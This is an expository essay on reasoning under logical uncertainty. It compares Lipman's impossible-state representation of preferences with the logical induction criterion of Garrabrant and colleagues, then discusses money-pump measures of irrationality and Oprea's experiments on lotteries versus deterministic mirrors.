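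The two constructions must also treat learning in the same way. Suppose someone tells the bettor that the ball is not yellow. In Lipman's theory, that sentence is not true in the unspecified state, so the state drops out. Red and black keep weights of 3/9 and 1/9, and the ticket on black is worth a quarter of $90, or $22.50. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the corresponding rule for updating capacities "optimistic". Under Dempster's rule, the weight of the unspecified state would instead pass to black, raising its probability to 5/8 and the ticket's value to $56.25. Lipman notes that the match between his states and Gilboa and Schmeidler's relies on their approach to updating.

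### Telling ambiguity from missing logic

The bettor in the table has nonadditive beliefs about the colours, but she has missed no deduction. She values the ticket on black at $15 if she learns that the ball is not red, and at the same price if she learns that it is black or yellow. The agent who cannot prove that a number with an even square is even, however, values the same bet differently after equivalent pieces of information. The impossible state that represents this cannot be described as what some group of possible states has in common. A change of price between equivalent pieces of information is therefore evidence of logical ignorance, but nonadditive prices are not.

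Logical ignorance does not have to make beliefs nonadditive. An agent that does not know a particular digit of √2 can assign probability 1/10 to each possible value, and these probabilities are additive. Coarse states built from logically possible ones cannot represent this uncertainty, because a model of the digits of √2 has only one logically possible state.

An agent can also have both problems at once. Suppose it gives each digit a probability of only 0.05 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to "some digit or other", an event that includes impossible states. If it is fully cautious, it values the box at 0.45 × $200 = $90 and takes the $100 instead, even though it is risk-neutral. It values the opposite bet, which pays $200 if the digit is 1, at $10. An observer who knew only that these two values add up to $100 instead of $200 could not tell whether the agent was betting on a digit it had not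 calculated or on an urn it had not looked into.

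## Logical induction and the efficient trader

A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make $20 from the agent that values the box at $180. Even if the agent is fully cautious in the way just described, it will sell the contents for $190 and lose $10. To construct a Dutch book, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not, so an agent that no bookmaker could exploit would have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, credit this general point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who made it in 1990.

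Eells, like Hacking before him, wanted a weaker requirement that a real reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one that limits the bookmaker as well as the agent. Their agent has to resist only bookmakers with limited computing time, and it may lose money even to them, as long as its losses do not grow without limit.

### Prices, proofs and traders

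The agent gives every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a number from 0 to 1. This number is both the agent's probability for the sentence and the price, in dollars, of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent must buy or sell at that price, so it cannot protect itself by asking more to sell a share than it offers to buy one, as Seidenfeld and colleagues' bettor can. A full set of these numbers is a *pricing*, and a *market* is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. Although it is called a market, its prices represent the changing opinions of a single agent.

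A *deductive process* produces a list of proved sentences that grows from day to day. For example, the list for day *n* might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The day's strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices so far, including that day's. The trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out the strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gain from one day's order is

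Σ *x*ᵢ · (*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of shares of sentence *i* that the trader buys (negative if it sells), *p*ᵢ is the price, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Since many of these sentences are still unproved, Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the gain in a range of *worlds*. A world makes every sentence either true or false, and the worlds used on a given day are those consistent with the sentences proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds contradict mathematics. For example, the 10,000th digit of √2 is both 1 and 2 in some worlds until the deductive process rules this out. The worlds play a similar role to Lipman's impossible states, but they depend on what remains unproved rather than on anyone's preferences.

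A trader *exploits* the market if its total gain, taken over all days and all the worlds that count on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and in some worlds it still loses the full amount. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained 50 cents for each day it has traded. It exploits the market because its loss never exceeds $4.50 while its gain grows without limit.

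A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but do not settle which. If a share of one costs 20 cents and a share of the other costs 30 cents, the pair costs 50 cents and will pay at least $1.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion rules out only losses that an efficient trader could increase without limit while risking a limited amount, so it does not protect the agent with the box from losing $20.

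### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The main difficulty is that the traders' orders depend on the prices, and the inductor must account for those orders when it sets the prices. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every possible price.

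The size of each order must therefore change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The table shows this for one sentence and two example traders. Trader A buys 2 × (0.3 − *p*) shares at price *p*, and trader B buys 0.6 − *p*. A minus sign means a sale.

| Price | Trader A | Trader B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
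| $0.20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $0.40 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $0.60 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

At 40 cents, A's sale cancels B's purchase. Whether the sentence is true or false, the two traders together gain nothing.

For many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined traders want to buy and lowers the price of each one they want to sell:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered, but never below 0 or above 1

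By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined traders buy only sentences that cost $1 and sell only sentences that cost nothing, so they cannot gain in any world. Those prices may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined traders can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Their total gains therefore never exceed $1.

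The algorithm must also combine infinitely many traders. One part scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget in any world not yet ruled out. Without these budgets, one trader's losses could offset another's gains. A second part merges the traders into one, adding more of them each day, so that the merged trader exploits the market if any efficient trader does. Since the merged trader never gains more than $1, no efficient trader exploits the market.

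### Betting on remote digits

Garrabrant and colleagues' agent eventually assigns a probability of about one in ten to a remote digit of π being 7, provided that the digit is hard enough to predict. The *n*th digit is too easy to predict, because a trader can calculate it in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is a number too long to write out. The sentence "this digit is 7" is still short, so a trader can bet on it long before anyone can check it.

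Suppose a share in the *n*th sentence on this list always costs 5 cents on day *n*, although one in ten of the sentences is true. A share is worth 10 cents on average, so a trader gains an average of 5 cents on each one it buys. After the deductive process has settled 1,000 of its shares, the trader will have paid $50 for them and received about $100.

If the trader bought a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up, because each proof takes far longer than the one before. There would always be a world in which all of these shares were worthless, so the trader's possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. It can limit its losses by never holding more than, say, 20 unsettled shares, which puts $1 at risk, and waiting for proofs before it buys more. This may take an extremely long time, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. The price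 therefore cannot stay at 5 cents, nor can it stay at 15 cents, because another trader could then profit by selling.

The trader skips many sentences while it waits, so the argument also requires that one in ten of the sentences it buys is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence *pseudorandom* if no strategy based on efficient computation and the market's prices can select infinitely many of its sentences with a different share of true ones. They prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches the share that is true. Nobody has proved that the digits of π behave this way. If some efficient method predicts the digits better than chance, a trader can use that method until the prices reflect it.

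This result distinguishes two people whom Schervish and colleagues' measure of incoherence treated alike. One gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, and the other gives 0.9 to a digit chosen for no good reason. Suppose a trader sells the second person a $1 bet on their chosen digit for 90 cents, and repeats this over a long list of unpredictable digits. The trader pays out one time in ten and gains an average of 80 cents per bet. The trader can't profit this way from the first person's prices.

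Reasonable prices can match past outcomes poorly. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if a certain remote digit is even and false if it is odd. An agent that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly everything it priced at 50 cents will have turned out true. Their main theorem on calibration therefore guarantees a good match between prices and outcomes only if the share of true sentences converges. A stronger version, about pseudorandom sequences, implies that the price approaches 50 cents in the block example. It applies only to selections spread out enough for earlier sentences to be settled before later ones come up.

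### Coherence, before and after the proofs

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. A trader could exploit any lasting violation of these conditions, much as in an ordinary Dutch book.

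The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when it dropped below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. The trader would risk $1 in total for an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be a world in which they all paid out.

For any sequence of theorems that a program can list efficiently, a logical inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however long the proof. This is a stronger property than each theorem's price eventually approaching 1, which an agent could achieve by pricing every sentence at 0 until it had a proof and then changing the price to 1. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For any particular input, one can prove it by running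 the program. A logical inductor comes to price "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" close to 1 by day *n*, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The same reasoning applies to equivalent descriptions. Suppose two slow programs provably give the same output for every input, and consider the sentences "the first program outputs 0 for input *n*" and "the second program outputs 0 for input *n*". If the first costs 60 cents and the second 50 cents, a trader can sell a share of the first and buy a share of the second, keeping 10 cents. Until the deductive process has established the equivalence, there may be a world in which only the first sentence is true and the trader loses 90 cents.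 Afterwards, the two shares cancel out in every remaining world and the 10 cents is certain. A trader could repeat this without limit if such gaps kept appearing, so the difference between the two prices on day *n* must shrink to nothing:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(ψₙ) → 0

Here φₙ and ψₙ are the *n*th pair of equivalent sentences, and Pₙ gives the prices on day *n*. The result follows from a general theorem about linear relations between sentences, and it holds for any efficiently listed sequence of provably equivalent pairs. The agent need not know whether either sentence is true. Like the patient in Blume and colleagues' theory, it may price a survival rate and the matching death rate differently. But if it faces an infinite list of such pairs, the difference in prices must shrink toward zero, often before the agent has a proof that the latest pair is equivalent.

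The agent's opinions about its own prices improve in a similar way. For the sentences that refer to their own price, the price on day *n* approaches 50 cents. The agent's price for the *n*th sentence in an efficiently listed sequence also approaches the price it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. So if the agent expects further thought to raise a price on average, it already has reason to raise that price.

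### How long the agent may have to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion. The rule on the blackboard concerns a single digit of √2. The price of "the digit is 1" must eventually approach 0, but the criterion permits any price on the day the agent chooses between the box and the cash.

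The agent cannot always work out how long to wait, either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that give every theorem probability one and add up correctly for sentences that provably exclude each other. They show that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that approaches such probabilities, but that no program can compute the probabilities themselves. The limiting prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic meet both conditions, so no program can compute them. This means that no program can calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of its limit, because such a program could be used to compute the limiting prices.

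Mercier and colleagues think that probabilities available only in the limit are useless to finite beings. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues' criticism has less force against the theorems about the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n*, because the agent actually has those prices. But we can't tell from those theorems how large *n* must be before the prices are any good.

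A logical inductor also gives up one attractive form of learning, since it need not become certain of a general claim after checking more and more instances. It may be nearly sure that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for each input in turn, but its price for "this holds for every input" stays below 1 in the limit because the axioms do not prove it. Mercier and colleagues examine a stronger requirement, that the probability of "some number has this property" must always equal the limit of the probabilities that one of the first *n* numbers has it. They show that every true sentence of arithmetic then gets probability 1 and every false sentence gets 0. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them.

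Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To test one list of prices, it has to consider the possible combinations of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. Thirty sentences allow more than a billion combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists before it finds one that works.

A logical inductor must take more than polynomial time to calculate its prices, even though the traders it resists are limited to polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time program could calculate the prices. A trader could run it to find the day's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents", then buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The continuity requirement would not prevent this, because the order would be a fixed number that did not vary with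 the prices. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time the deductive process settled one of these sentences, so it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter definition of efficiency, such as a time limit proportional to *n*², would allow faster inductors, but these would miss more patterns.

### Prices without choices

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the criterion in essentially its 2016 form. It discusses programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such a program may need to estimate how likely the other is to cooperate before it can find a proof. A logical inductor would supply a price for "the other program cooperates" and revise it as proofs arrived.

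That price alone does not determine whether the program should cooperate. Traders in logical induction gain and lose dollars, but the agent whose opinions the prices represent has no utility function and no options to choose between. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists among the algorithm's drawbacks that it does not "think about what to think about". Savage had asked for a theory that took account of the cost of thinking. The logical induction criterion does not require the agent to calculate the digit of √2 before other digits, even when $200 depends on it.

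## Whether axioms or resistance to exploitation should set the standard

Lipman's theory and the logical induction criterion both allow an agent to doubt a digit of √2, but they set different standards for the agent. Lipman requires the agent's preferences to meet conditions that let a theorist describe it as maximizing expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficiently computable trader can keep taking the agent's money indefinitely. An agent can always meet Lipman's conditions and still lose money to the same trader every day.

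### What each standard judges

| | Representation with impossible states | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ranking of acts for each piece of information | A price for every sentence on every day, and a process that proves theorems |
| What the theorist derives | States, probabilities, utilities and payments in impossible states | Limits on how the prices develop |
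| What the starting point identifies | Which equivalences the agent recognizes, but not its probabilities | The agent's probabilities, because they are the prices |
| What counts as failure | Rankings that no set of states fits | An efficient trader with limited losses and unlimited gains |
| Whether the agent must improve | No | Yes, but not by any particular date |

Lipman's conditions apply to the rankings an agent holds once it has finished thinking. An agent that will never see that a number with an even square must be even fits his theory as well as one that will see it tomorrow. This is acceptable if the aim is to describe people. Dekel and Lipman argue that positive economic theory (the study of what people do, not what they should do) aims at predictions and understanding, and predicting agents who never see such an implication requires a theory that fits them. Lipman also values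 axioms because they let theorists compare very different models of limited reasoning within one framework.

Logical induction applies to a history of beliefs, which Garrabrant and colleagues picture as a spreadsheet that a reasoner fills in, with a row for each sentence and a new column of probabilities each day. Most people know at once that "1 + 1 is even", but they have to count before they can judge the same claim about a long row of ones. Writing down each day's probabilities separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out, and means that nobody has to infer its beliefs from its choices.

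The criterion also replaces a list of axioms. Earlier authors had proposed many properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. For example, a reasoner should not be certain of a claim without a proof, and if it knows that two claims are incompatible, their probabilities should not add up to more than one. Garrabrant and colleagues derive formal versions of ten such properties from the criterion alone. This gives a reason for requiring each property, since a reasoner without it could be exploited, whereas the only reason given for Lipman's conditions is that an agent that meets them is easier to describe.

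### Any prices fit some set of impossible states

The two standards differ most for an agent that names a price for each sentence, as it can in Blume and colleagues' theory. The following derivation is original, though it needs only elementary probability.

Suppose the agent prices $1 tickets on *n* sentences at *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ dollars, where each price is between 0 and 1. Let a state be any way of making each sentence true or false, whether or not the result is consistent. Give each state *s* the probability

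μ(*s*) = *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × … × *q*ₙ(*s*)

where *q*ᵢ(*s*) is *p*ᵢ if sentence *i* is true in *s*, and 1 − *p*ᵢ if it is false. This is the *product measure*, and it treats the sentences as though a separate biased coin decided each one. The probabilities of all the states therefore add up to one, and the states in which sentence *i* is true have a total probability of *p*ᵢ. So whatever prices the agent names, each one is the expected value of its ticket under some probability measure.

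Suppose a slow program provably outputs 0, 1 or 2. The agent prices "the output is even" at 50 cents, "the output is 0" at 30 cents and "the output is 2" at 35 cents. It prices the event below the combined price of its parts, as people often do when a description lists the ways an event could happen. The table gives the product measure and another measure that fits the same prices.

| Even | 0 | 2 | Possible? | Product measure | Another measure |
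|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Yes | 9.75% | 22.5% |
| True | False | True | Yes | 12.25% | 27.5% |
| False | False | False | Yes | 22.75% | 42.5% |
| True | True | True | No | 5.25% | 0% |
| True | False | False | No | 22.75% | 0% |
| False | True | False | No | 9.75% | 0% |
| False | False | True | No | 12.25% | 0% |
| False | True | True | No | 5.25% | 7.5% |

The impossible states have a total probability of 55.25% under the product measure and 7.5% under the other. For any total from 7.5% to 100%, some measure fits the same prices. Requiring every possible state to have positive probability, as Lipman does, would rule out only the 100%. An observer can therefore infer very little from the prices about how much confidence the agent places in the impossible states.

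If the theorist may use any impossible states, requiring that an agent be representable does not constrain its price for any sentence. Lipman's theorem does require equal prices for tickets on equivalent sentences, which it treats as the same act, but his proof relies little on the probabilities. A theorist can also restrict the states. For instance, if exactly one of a sentence and its negation must be true in every state, their prices have to add up to a dollar. Each such restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent understands, and the theorist has to defend it separately.

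### Fifteen cents a round

A trader can profit from the same three prices. It buys a ticket on "even" from the agent for 50 cents and sells the agent tickets on "0" and "2" for a total of 65 cents. If the output is 0 or 2, the trader collects a dollar on the "even" ticket and pays a dollar on one of the other two. If the output is 1, none of the tickets pays. The trader keeps 15 cents in every case, although the agent, judging by the product measure, considers each trade fair.

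How soon a logical inductor must stop losing this money depends on how hard it is to discover that the tickets cancel out. The easiest case is when the parts are "the output is even and it is 0" and "the output is even and it is not 0". The meanings of "and" and "not" are enough to show that these make up "the output is even". Those meanings hold in every world that Garrabrant and colleagues use, so the trader's 15 cents is certain from the first day.

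With the original sentences, the trader risks losing $1.85 a round until the deductive process proves that the program outputs only 0, 1 or 2. Before then, there may be a world in which "0" and "2" are both true and "even" is false. After the proof, the trader is certain to gain 15 cents a round, so a logical inductor must eventually close the gap for this program.

Suppose there is an endless list of such programs. If some efficient procedure can write out the list, the gap for the *n*th program on day *n* must shrink towards zero, even when the proof for that program comes much later. The trader does not have to know why the tickets cancel, because the criterion covers every efficient strategy, including one that happens to bet on the right pattern. But if no efficient procedure can pick out the programs, the gap for the *n*th program may still be 15 cents on day *n*, however large *n*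 is. The agent then only has to close each gap eventually.

If impossible states are allowed, the axioms permit any price on a single day. So does the trader criterion, because it ignores any finite run of mistakes. But an agent that never corrects its mispricing fails the trader criterion while still satisfying the axioms.

A person might be harder to exploit. Ahn and Ergin's consumer, for example, would price "even" at the sum of its parts if she saw all three tickets together.

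### Reading beliefs off a representation

An agent may fit a representation without having the beliefs it contains. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. Likewise, an agent that takes $190 instead of the box may believe the digit has a one in ten chance of being 1, or it may simply refuse any offer whose terms mention a square root. A model with an impossible state would represent the agent equally well in either case.

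Meacham and Weisberg present a dilemma to theorists who want the derived probabilities and utilities to be more than a summary of choices. If the theorist claims that these are people's actual degrees of belief and desire, the claim is empirical and the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, which is hard to reconcile with maximizing expected utility. If the theorist instead defines "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem yields, everyone who has them automatically maximizes expected utility, and there is no point in telling anyone to do so.

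The same difficulty affects attempts to justify expected utility as a norm. In another example, Jones expects the most utility from drinking the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His preferences may still match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility. If rationality requires only that his preferences match those of some expected utility maximizer, Jones has done nothing irrational.

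Lipman avoids the dilemma by claiming only that agents act *as if* they maximize expected utility over his states. Meacham and Weisberg reply that turning this claim into a norm makes the theorem redundant, because telling people to act as if they maximized expected utility is just telling them to obey the axioms, which was the starting assumption. This is a good objection to using the theorem to justify a norm, but it matters less to an economist who wants a formula because it is easier to apply than a list of axioms.

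The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding the norm that someone more confident of one event than another should prefer a prize that depends on the first. He argued that a person who obeys this norm and the axioms must have beliefs that follow the laws of probability. But Meacham and Weisberg show that other numbers would work as well. For example, one can replace every probability *p* below 1 with 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) − 2, so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers violate all the axioms of probability, but they put events in the same order and so support the same preferences.

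Lyle Zynda had already drawn a more radical conclusion in 2000. On his view, different numbers that fit the same preferences are only different ways of writing down the same state of mind. Someone may really think rain more likely than snow, but there is no further fact about whether she thinks it one and a half times as likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. Hardly anyone needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes longer, presumably because the probabilities are closer together.

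The 15-cent loss supports their objection. The agent ranks the ticket on "even" first, the ticket on "2" second and the ticket on "0" third. Another agent who priced them at 50, 26 and 24 cents would rank them in the same order but lose nothing, so the ranking does not reveal the fault.

A longer ranking could reveal it. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, measures a person's probabilities by comparing events with sequences of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If someone thinks these equally likely, and thinks rain at least as likely as 307 of them together but less likely than 308, her probability of rain is about 0.30. The method uses only bets with one good prize and one bad one, so it works even for people who choose badly among more complicated options. Neth cites an experiment with these two lotteries:

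- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

Most subjects chose the second, although for any amount of money the first is at least as likely to pay that much.

Applied to the agent's prices, the method matches "0" with 307 sequences and "2" with 358, but "even" with only 512 instead of about 665. If "even" is just the event that the output is 0 or 2, these comparisons violate Neth's axiom that adding the same winning outcome to two bets must not change which one the agent prefers. Neth's theory excludes agents whose beliefs are not additive. A theorist can include this agent by adding impossible states, but to measure their probabilities, the agent must rank bets on them, such as a ticket that pays if the output is both 0 and 2. Lipman designed his theory to avoid asking for such preferences, which is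 one reason his probabilities are not unique.

Another approach is to stop deriving probabilities from preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes dominance as the most basic requirement on preferences: an agent must prefer an option that does better in every state. If only the possible states count, dominance rules out the three trades taken together, since the agent loses 15 cents in each of those states. But the agent gains $1.85 in the impossible state in which "0" and "2" are true and "even" is false, so whether dominance rules out the trades depends on which states are included.

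Logical induction avoids having to infer beliefs only because Garrabrant and colleagues stipulate that the prices are the beliefs. Someone whose private degree of belief was 8, on the strange scale above, could still trade at 90 cents without ever losing to anyone. Resistance to exploitation tests the prices an agent trades at, and whether a person's prices express her beliefs is a question for psychology.

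### Bets that nobody offers

A common objection to exploitation arguments is that bets nobody offers prove nothing. No bookmaker offers the agent daily bets on slow programs, and an agent that had already lost 15 cents several times might stop trading.

Resistance to exploitation can matter even when nobody is there to exploit the agent, partly because a trader in logical induction represents a pattern. If an efficient trader can profit without limit, the agent has missed a rule, quick enough to calculate, that identifies where its prices are too high or too low. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance, but gives morning rain 30% and rain only later in the day 35%, has made conflicting forecasts even if nobody bets on them. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the traders are procedures that the reasoner runs itself to set its prices. The complaint that the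 trades are hypothetical also applies to axioms, since Savage's agent has to rank a vast number of acts that nobody will ever offer it.

The answer shows that a permanent gap is a fault in the agent's beliefs, but not that the fault is worth correcting. Traders count a dollar lost on a useless program the same as a dollar lost on an important contract, but an agent with better things to think about might sensibly ignore the first loss. Whether real traders find and remove such gaps depends on how actual markets work.

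Resistance to exploitation still has the better claim to be a standard for beliefs. The axioms with impossible states allow an agent to keep the 15-cent gap forever, even after seeing the proof. To exclude that agent, a theorist has to add the missing logical relation by hand, whereas the traders exclude the agent without anyone listing the relation in advance. The axioms are more useful for describing what a particular person will choose this week, because resistance to exploitation permits any finite run of mistakes and so predicts nothing about a single week.

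### The size of a failure

An agent can only pass or fail each standard. Economists who study consumers have had a similar problem, because a shopper's purchases are either consistent with maximizing some fixed utility function or not. They have proposed several measures of how far purchases depart from this consistency. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* traces these measures to a 1973 proposal by Sydney Afriat, who asked how much one would have to adjust a consumer's budgets to remove every violation. Others looked for the largest consistent set of purchases or counted the violations.

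Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead measure how much money someone could extract from the consumer. Suppose a shopper makes these purchases:

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bag of rice | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 loaves, 2 bags | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 loaves, 4 bags | $10 | $8 |

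In the first week, she chooses the basket with more bread although the other is cheaper, so she seems to prefer it. In the second week, she seems to prefer the basket with more rice. Someone who bought the cheaper basket each week would pay $16 for the pair and could sell it to her for the $20 she is willing to spend. The profit is $4, or 20% of her spending. For a longer cycle of choices, the calculation is

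index = Σ (cost of the basket chosen − cost, at the same prices, of the next basket in the cycle) ÷ total spending

Echenique and colleagues applied their *money pump index* to records of households' food purchases. They found many violations, but most were small. Using the index as a statistical test that allows for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

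The agent with the three tickets loses 15 cents for every 65 cents it spends, or 23%. This percentage, like rates of incoherence, depends on what one divides by. One agent might keep the 15-cent gap for a million rounds and then close it for good, having lost $150,000. Another might reduce the gap to one cent at once but never remove it, losing $10,000 over the same million rounds. The first agent can satisfy the logical induction criterion, but the second cannot. The second would do better on any measure based on losses so far, and most people deciding whose prices to use would prefer it.

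A loss alone does not show what caused it. A shopper may have missed a cheaper basket, or her tastes may have changed from one week to the next, in which case she made no mistake. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) also distinguishes two notions of a money pump, corresponding to two notions of utility maximization, so the same purchases may count as a failure under one and not the other.

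The index can also be hard to calculate. Echenique and colleagues suggested using its mean or median over a consumer's violations. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that both figures are computationally hard to calculate and so impractical for large data sets such as supermarket scanner records. An economist may therefore know that a shopper is exploitable without being able to calculate by how much on average.

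## What experiments and markets show about unrecognized logical relations

Shopping records do not show whether someone missed a cheaper basket or changed her tastes. An experimenter can rule out a change of tastes by offering a fixed sum of money that people must calculate from a description. Anyone who then names the wrong price has failed to work out what the offer is worth. Oprea (2024) did this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* and compared the errors with people's choices among lotteries.

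### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, each containing some amount of money. In a lottery, the subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In what he calls a *deterministic mirror*, the subject received the average of all 100. If 90 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. A person who dislikes risk may reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but nobody has a good reason to value the mirror at less. In Savage's framework the mirror is the same act as a sure $22.50, just as Lipman's box containing 200 × 1 dollars is the same act as a sure $200.

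The main run had 184 subjects, recruited online in April 2023. Each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the two sets in random order. For most tasks, the subject chose, on each line of a list, between the boxes and a sum of money that rose by $1 a line. The line at which she switched gave her valuation. One subject in five received the outcome of a randomly selected choice on top of a fixed payment.

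Oprea chose lotteries known to produce the patterns behind *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. People tend to overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and they do the reverse with losses. Subjects made the same errors when they valued the mirrors.

| Contents of the 100 boxes | What the mirror pays | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hold $25, 90 hold nothing | $2.50 | Valued too high |
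| 90 hold $25, 10 hold nothing | $22.50 | Valued too low |
| 10 hold −$25, 90 hold nothing | −$2.50 | Treated as a larger loss |
| 90 hold −$25, 10 hold nothing | −$22.50 | Treated as a smaller loss |

Oprea finds this pattern about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Subjects also seemed averse to losses in mirrors where they could not lose money. In one task, half the boxes held −$10 and half held a gain that rose from line to line. At a gain of $15, the mirror pays $2.50 for certain, yet many subjects accepted only at higher gains. This effect was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value in lotteries (the correlation was 0.62 for errors in the direction of prospect theory). For 59% of subjects, the pattern was no stronger in lotteries than in mirrors.

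Oprea concludes that much of what economists call attitudes to risk is a response to *complexity*, by which he means the effort or difficulty of working out what an option is worth. Hard arithmetic does not seem to cause the errors, which barely changed when he gave 90 subjects a version with 4 boxes instead of 100, and sometimes $20 instead of $25. Most adults can work out three quarters of $20, so these subjects probably did not try. They resemble Savage's bettor, who saves herself the trouble of a calculation, more than someone who cannot prove a theorem. When Oprea multiplied the payments by five and used 113 university students, the errors shrank slightly but did not disappear. Lipman expected agents to draw finer distinctions as the stakes rise, but this version does not test that idea cleanly because it changed the subjects and their training along with the stakes.

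### Careless answers or a common shortcut?

Before valuing lotteries and mirrors, subjects answered multiple-choice questions about how each paid. In a comment also titled *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) report that 75% of subjects got at least one question wrong. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at exactly their payout and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this reading, the subjects who understood the experiment made few logical errors and had real attitudes to risk.

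Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how careless answers could produce the rest of the pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, most random answers are too high for the mirror with ten full boxes, which pays $2.50, and too low for the mirror that pays $22.50. If one person in five picked a number on that scale at random and everyone else answered correctly, the average answers would be about $4.50 and $20.50.

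| Mirror pays | Mean valuation | Median valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

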